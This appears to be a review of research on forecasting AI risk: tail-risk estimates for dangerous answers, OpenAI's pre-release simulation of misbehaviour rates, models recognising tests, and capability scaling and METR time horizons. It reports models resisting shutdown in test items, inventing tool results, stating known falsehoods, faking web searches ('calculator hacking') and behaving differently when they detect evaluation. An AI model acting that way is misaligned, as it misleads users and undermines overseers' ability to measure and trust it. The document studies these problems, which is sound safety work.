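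Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, implies that for many distributions the upper end of this plot is close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make their forecasts. The forecasts therefore depend on ten queries and could change considerably with a different sample.

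To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's probabilities for each word, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers.

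Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these misses probably matter little, because they concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Their method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

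They also tested forecasts of misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions such as whether a model would resist being shut down. Across 100,000 different opening instructions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no instruction in the small test has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was much smaller.

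All these tests assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting one pool of queries. Their results show that the line can be extended to more queries of the same kind, but not what happens when attackers notice which queries work and write more like them. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

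*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a later method that measures a query's elicitation probability with fewer samples. It steers the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and corrects for the difference in probability between the two versions. If a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance from the original model and a one-in-a-thousand chance from the unsafe version, each occurrence gets a weight of one thousandth. The method can measure rare answers to a known query, but it doesn't predict which queries people will send.

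### Rates before and after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared predicted misbehaviour with misbehaviour after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flagged became the forecast. After release, the same graders scored real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

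The typical forecast was fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast might be 15 in 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Because the same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, this comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders overlook.

For GPT-5.4, some of the forecasts were far off. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

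| Behaviour | Measured, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

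In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that the rate would fall, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted value.

Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each behaviour's rate would be the same as in the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed count, so frequent behaviours have the most influence on the average. Twenty behaviours in one model is also a small sample, and leaving out just one of them, the false facts, would have given the simulation the better average.

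The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast on 8 of 11. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only the cases where a no-change forecast is most wrong, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be. Comparing the simulation with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts, is fairer because those tests can predict a change. Among large changes in disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

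Three of the six failed predictions from the difficult prompts involved extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts on this topic, so the prompts predicted no change. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers on the topic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A small test on which every model scores perfectly can't reveal changes in behaviour this rare.

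Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then, the two weeks of conversations they used to measure the outcomes had ended. Nobody on the team had looked at those outcomes, which prevents deliberate fitting, but only the March forecasts were strictly prospective. The March forecasts did not do significantly better than either alternative. The April forecasts at first did significantly better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse, which weakened the result to p = 0.047.

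One early forecast also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, which estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. That implies 46.6 violations per 100,000, which is closer to the measured 63.4 than the April forecast of 36.5, even though the April forecast used an improved simulation.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the measured rates. The remaining differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The errors therefore came mainly from the simulated environment behaving differently from the real one, and less from changes in the mix of conversations. Web searches and other tools are especially hard to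 reproduce because their results keep changing.

The mix of conversations still matters when the data are old. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Researchers without access to a company's records could still make rough forecasts from public data like this.

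### Behaviours too rare or too new to appear

Simulation can't measure how often a behaviour occurs if the behaviour never appears in the sample. OpenAI puts the practical limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

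Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their automated audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. For a 95% chance that all ten kinds occur at least that often, each must be common enough to occur about 20 times on average. The search therefore rules out only new kinds that occur in more than about 20 in 700,000 conversations, or one in 35,000.

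There is little evidence that the audit detects new behaviour. The only new misbehaviour the researchers know of in this period was calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. With one success in one attempt, the zero-failure limit on the miss rate is 95%.

Anthropic's incidents arose in a situation that its pre-release tests did not include, so testing more conversations would not have helped. None of those tests had used a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests did not warn of misalignment so severe, and says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem.

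### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate of misbehaviour will then be a tenth of the true rate. If it passes 299 tests, only about 30 of them are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. The measured rate can also be too high if the model treats the test as role-play.

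Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise tests by showing transcripts to a separate copy of the model. The copy classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. So replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, at least for a single reply in an ordinary chat.

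Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic looked for this with a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. The tool indicated recognition in 16% of trials of a destructive coding task and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, so these percentages are rough estimates.

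A test result can still be informative when the model recognises the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between clues in the task and clues in the environment. A task that looks like a test will also look like one in real use, so the model should behave similarly in both settings. But if the clue exists only in the test environment, such as an unrealistic set of files, the model may behave differently in real use. To separate the two kinds of clue, the UK institute collected records of its own staff using Claude for real work and compared them with its tests.

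Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to the system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo's preliminary tests found no severe misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the tests provided little evidence about the model's alignment.

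## Can a jump in capability be predicted from smaller or earlier models?

Before training a large model, developers can often tell how well it will predict text, but they have much more trouble telling what it will be able to do. To forecast how well it will predict text, they use a scaling law, a formula fitted to small models that relates their size, data or computing power to their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. It is the average, in nats, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 nats.

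The simplest scaling law is L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training (the compute), and b is negative. As compute grows, aC^b shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches c, which no amount of compute can remove. If b is −0.15, each tenfold increase in compute cuts aC^b by 29%.

Such formulas can stay accurate well beyond the range of compute they were fitted on. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. These percentages make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because much of the loss may be the fixed part c, which more compute can't reduce. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats and c is 1.7. An error of 1% is then 0.02 nats, or about 7%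 of the part that compute can reduce. If b is −0.15, that is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 50%.

The small models also need careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. No law was visible when only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings were tried at each size, but trying 256 produced an accurate one. Even then, laws fitted to different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged far from it, mostly because the estimates of c varied widely.

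### From loss to task scores

To forecast an ability, a developer has to convert the predicted loss into a task score. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability such as long addition affects very few tokens, so the ability can improve a great deal while the loss hardly changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for tasks as substantially noisier and less reliable than those for loss.

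Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.20 to 0.30, but also raises that of one wrong option from 0.10 to 0.35. Its score on the question drops from 1 to 0 because the wrong option is now more probable than the right one. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as that of the right one.

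### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this gap between loss and ability a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

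Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied the next year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jumps came mostly from harsh scoring. For example, if an answer has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors on different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong steps |
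|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 0.4 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about 1 percentage point to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 55. The number of wrong steps falls steadily throughout. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. With 200 questions, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.70 has an 85% chance of getting none right, the same score as a model with no ability.

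Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on arithmetic, using four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. As size increased, the models seemed to become able to do long sums suddenly when every digit had to be right, but they improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. After the researchers added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict scoring.

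They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had marked emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of just two of the collection's 39 scores, exact match or multiple choice. This share would be less striking if most tasks used those two scores anyway. As a more direct check, they rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model assigns to each option.

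### What the reply leaves open

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a plan with one fatal mistake fails. Even when per-step accuracy rises smoothly, working programs can still arrive abruptly for the people who use or fear them.

Finding a smooth curve once the results are in is also easier than predicting where it will go. Someone who had only the models at 0.90 per step would have had to predict that the next one would reach 0.98. A forecast of 0.97 would give a 54% chance of getting the whole answer right, when the true figure is 67%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is not strictly true.

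Some jumps remain even when the score is continuous. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on certain tasks, models show the ability only once their loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the score is continuous. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learning addition fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly, even when the score was the model's loss on its worst token. If larger models are mainly more likely to land in the good cluster, a single run at each size can show or hide a jump by luck.

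A jump can also have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that the abilities Wei and colleagues listed work this way, but the result refutes the claim that scoring explains every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still an open question which of them reflect a real change inside the model.

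### Forecasts tested on larger models

The best-known forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

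For HumanEval, OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) equals αC^(−k), where α and k are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues later used the same idea to explain jumps. In the 20-step example, −ln(p^20) is 20 × (−ln p), which falls smoothly as the per-step success rate p rises, even though the overall pass rate jumps.

OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. It shows the result for only the third-easiest group and calls the prediction very accurate without giving a numerical error. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method only covers problems that every small model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts, so it leaves out the problems that small models never solve, which are the ones where a jump would be surprising. OpenAI also says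 HumanEval is one of several measures it had learned to predict, but reports no registered prediction for any other.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark scores for 77 existing models from 21 families instead of training their own. They found that three weighted combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from these three combinations.

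Ruan and colleagues included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. In their standard split, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested it on the 30 trained with more. Many of the 47 already scored nearly perfectly on the two arithmetic tasks, so the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute to make the test harder. Their predictions for the stronger models had a much smaller squared error than predictions from compute alone.

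Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they tested the same formulas on 20 newer models and reported that the predictions held up again. The newer models included Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with more than 400 times the compute of Llama-2-7B.

However, to predict how Llama 3.1 405B does on an emergent task, the method needs that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. Someone who hasn't trained the model yet would first have to predict those scores, either from compute within one family of models or from release dates, as Pimpale and colleagues did, and the errors of the two steps would combine. Ruan and colleagues mostly showed that an ability that appears suddenly when plotted against compute can rise smoothly when plotted against other abilities. They report equally good predictions for AI agents, but they held out only the top 10%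 of models for that test, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

### Predicting a jump from models that score at chance

Only one of these three projects tried to predict a jump from models that hadn't begun to make it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, meaning those with higher loss, and that more fine-tuning examples move the jump to still weaker models. They measured where the jump occurs with different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

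Snell and colleagues' formula treats performance as flat until the loss L falls to a point E, and as rising in a straight line as the loss falls further: A × max(E − L, 0) + B. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D through E = k(log D)^α + C, where C is a fitted constant, not compute. They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the result against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

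On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To see how early a prediction could succeed, they removed the strongest 3B versions from the fit. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they could still predict the jump from models with 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 1.9 on a common sense task, and 2.3 on a grammar task.

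This is much less than OpenAI's factor of 1,000, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge, but they were solving a harder problem. Three details make the result less secure. The larger models already existed, so this was a backtest. The factor for GSM8K is based on the earliest successful prediction, but a later one, made with more data, narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks, so the error of the best formula may be slightly too low. In a further check, they correctly predicted that a second series of models, trained on different data, would make the jump on MMLU before the first series did.

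An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practical terms. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that the jump would come at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2 was available.

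### Trends that reversed

Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won. Among OpenAI's earlier models, accuracy fell with size. GPT-4 reversed that trend, whereas extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a further drop.

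One plausible explanation is that the smallest models answer mostly at random, somewhat better ones answer according to who won, and the best also take the odds into account. The scores from before the reversal are also consistent with a continuing decline, so nobody could have predicted the reversal from them. GPT-4 probably differed from the earlier models in more than size, so the reversal may not be due to scale alone.

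Reversals can make safety forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic. A harmful tendency that grows with model size may shrink in still larger models, and a weakness that seems to limit a dangerous ability may disappear in the next model.

### How often task scaling laws hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling and sorted them by the shape of their trends. Only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth way that the usual formula requires. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify as predictable.

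The same task could also produce differently shaped trends in different experiments. The 46-task project and a second project both tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Performance changed direction in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The two projects used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. The text used to measure loss also affected the results. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on a reading task than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

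The 39% figure comes from 46 tasks in one project, so it should not be read as the chance that a law will hold for a new task. Some apparent irregularity also comes from testing too narrow a range of models. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the second project but a clearer one in the first, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties.

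Lourie and Cho returned to the subject in 2026, with Lotfi and Ullrich, in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The paper adopts an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size or design differs. This is enough to choose between two designs, because the one that reaches any given loss with less compute is better. But the finding can't be used to predict which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached, and it fails when the training data change, as they usually do between one commercial model and the next.

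### Newer methods

Other recent work reports small errors when predicting over short ranges. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using loss. It predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within 3 percentage points on average, but its fit excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) extrapolated loss and a combined task score to a model with 8 times the largest compute in the fit, and both results were close to the predicted curves. This test used only one run, and a combined score can change smoothly even when scores on individual tasks jump.

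*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learned from the training histories of public models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not learned from. But an average over tasks is a poor test of whether the method predicts jumps, because it can hide one large miss. An average error of 1.99 points could mean that 65 forecasts were off by 1.5 points and one was off by 34.

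*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a method like Snell and colleagues' but with hints instead of fine-tuning. It gives small models hints of varying strength, fits one law to compute and hint strength together, then sets the hint strength to zero to forecast larger models left out of the fit. Both methods help a weak model until it shows some of the ability, then estimate performance without the help. They depend on the help acting as greater scale does, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know why fine-tuning changes where the jump occurs.

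### Signals inside a network

Another approach is to watch a network's internals during training for signs that an ability is about to appear. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, performs at chance on new ones for thousands of steps, then quite suddenly learns to generalise. If something inside the network changes gradually during those steps, that change could serve as a warning.

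Nanda, Chan and colleagues found such a change in 2023. They analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and worked out that it turns the numbers into rotations. They then defined progress measures, which track how far this rotation method has formed, and saw it develop well before the network's answers improved. This shows that the jump had a gradual cause, but it was not a forecast, because they defined the measures after the jump by studying the finished network. For a new ability, nobody would know in advance which method to look for.

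The local learning coefficient, which comes from statistical theory, requires no such knowledge. It describes how freely the network's weights can vary without raising the loss much. If halving the tolerated increase in loss halves the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within it, the coefficient is 1. If the volume falls to a quarter, the coefficient is 2. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used changes in this coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages. Although the coefficient was defined before anyone saw those stages, the stages were identified in retrospect.

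Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, criticizes the field for proposing many warning signs without scoring them as forecasts, with a lead time and a false alarm rate. Howe's own tests on 466 grokking runs show why this scoring matters. One signal, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a preplanned test on new runs it raised false alarms and responded largely to Howe's changes to the training rather than to the coming jump. Another, the overall size of the weights, worked well on ordinary runs but gave no warning when Howe altered the training to hold that size fixed.

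Howe got better results with a different signal when predicting induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Previous research had found that a simpler component, which looks back at the preceding token, forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting point, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component crossed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the networks crossed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). Training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

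Howe then fixed the rule, which forecasts that induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new networks to test it. The forecast was right for all 10 networks with a wider design and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The test was prospective, but researchers already understood this jump.

Howe also looked for conditions that would break the rule and found two. In a language where looking at the preceding token is useful in its own right, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Also requiring an early behavioural sign removed those false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting the jump at about 1.19 times the training step of the alarm. This version was right for all 5 networks in a final test at a new learning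 rate.

The repaired rule gave no false alarms on the 33 networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. By the zero-failure formula, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 8.7%, or higher if the networks count as fewer than 33 independent cases. Howe worked alone and recorded the predictions in a public code repository, not with an outside registry.

The same order of events appears in larger public models. Howe predicted beforehand that the simpler component would come before induction in two families from the Allen Institute for AI, and it did. But public models can't be used to test predictions of when an individual run will acquire induction, because all five series that Howe examined from another family, Pythia, acquired it after the same amount of training text.

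Applying this to the most capable models would require a known precursor for each ability, and most abilities that worry safety researchers don't have one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves it to future research to find the loss at which planning or advanced reasoning appears. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it can't compare runs to learn the usual delay between the precursor and the ability, or count false alarms in runs where the ability never appears.

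## What can a single history of AI progress establish?

AI has developed only once. Hundreds of models have release dates and scores, but the leading ones mostly come from a few companies that buy the same chips, read the same papers, hire each other's staff and train on much of the same text. If a new training method raises every company's scores in the same year, thirty points on a chart may rise above the old trend because of that one change.

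Having only one history of AI progress matters more for some questions than for others. Data on many well-measured models helps researchers tell whether measured ability rose faster in 2025 than in 2022. But to learn whether speed-ups usually last, they need many speed-ups to study, and AI has had perhaps one or two.

Comparing benchmarks, companies and types of task helps with the first of these questions. A rise on only one benchmark may come from leaked answers, and a rise at only one company may come from that company's own discovery or from the way it scores its models. But parallel trends within one history don't provide as much evidence as separate histories would. If ten trend lines each have a correlation of 0.8 with all the others, the formula for the effective number of cases shows that they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent lines. A hundred such lines would carry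 no more than 1.25 independent lines.

A trend in AI progress measured on one kind of work may be a poor guide to progress on another. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that models handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and in software, but that the tasks they can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although better-paid jobs should take people longer.

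### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa is one of the main creators of the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It does not measure how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

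To calculate it, METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

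The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The answer depends on which models the line includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of working time, at each rate. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, after METR corrected a mistake in its method that March.

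| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

All three figures describe the same record, and the models released since 2024 contribute to every one of them. Choosing one for a forecast requires an opinion about causes. One reason to use the shortest window is that companies began training models to reason at length in 2024, so older models may be a poor guide to current methods. The case for the longest window is that a short one contains fewer models, and people tend to propose a new starting date after they have seen the line steepen. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, among the most important results of the original work, and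 puts much less weight on the horizon of any particular model.

### Wide error bars and few long tasks

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about 3.5 doublings, or ten months of progress at the fastest of the three rates. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals imply. He still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

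METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its own data and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the set, but they can't show how a model would do on kinds of task the set lacks, such as those that take a person more than 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated horizons of the best models. The fitted curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point further out. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

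Other reasonable changes also lower the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Excluding the published tasks changed the result mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects the difference simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect a result.

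The adjustment for task lengths corrects for a separate problem, errors in the lengths themselves. People vary in how long they take, and when nobody has recorded a successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To adjust for this, METR adds further errors to the data and extrapolates from their effect, but it warns against relying on the exact result.

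These errors threaten claims about recent acceleration more than they threaten the long trend. The adjustment made little difference to models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, or 0.64 of a doubling. If a line drawn through only the first and last models gives a doubling time of 89 days, lowering the last point by 36% lengthens the doubling time to 97 days when the models are two years apart, and to about 130 days when they are six months apart.

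Kwa similarly argues that because METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, even a consistent error in the lengths of the longer ones would barely affect the overall doubling time. But his colleague Tom Cunningham points out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If METR systematically misjudges their length, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

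### Four curves through the same data

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. A reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tests whether the data favour that line over other shapes. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer different questions. It gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, which depends on the task's length but can vary among tasks of the same length. The analysis then assumes that ability has followed one of four curves over time.

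All four fitted the data about equally well, but their predictions for later years are very different. The table gives the average predicted date for two horizons. Some forecasters associate the longer one, 125 years of human work, with AI that can fully automate programming.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
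| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
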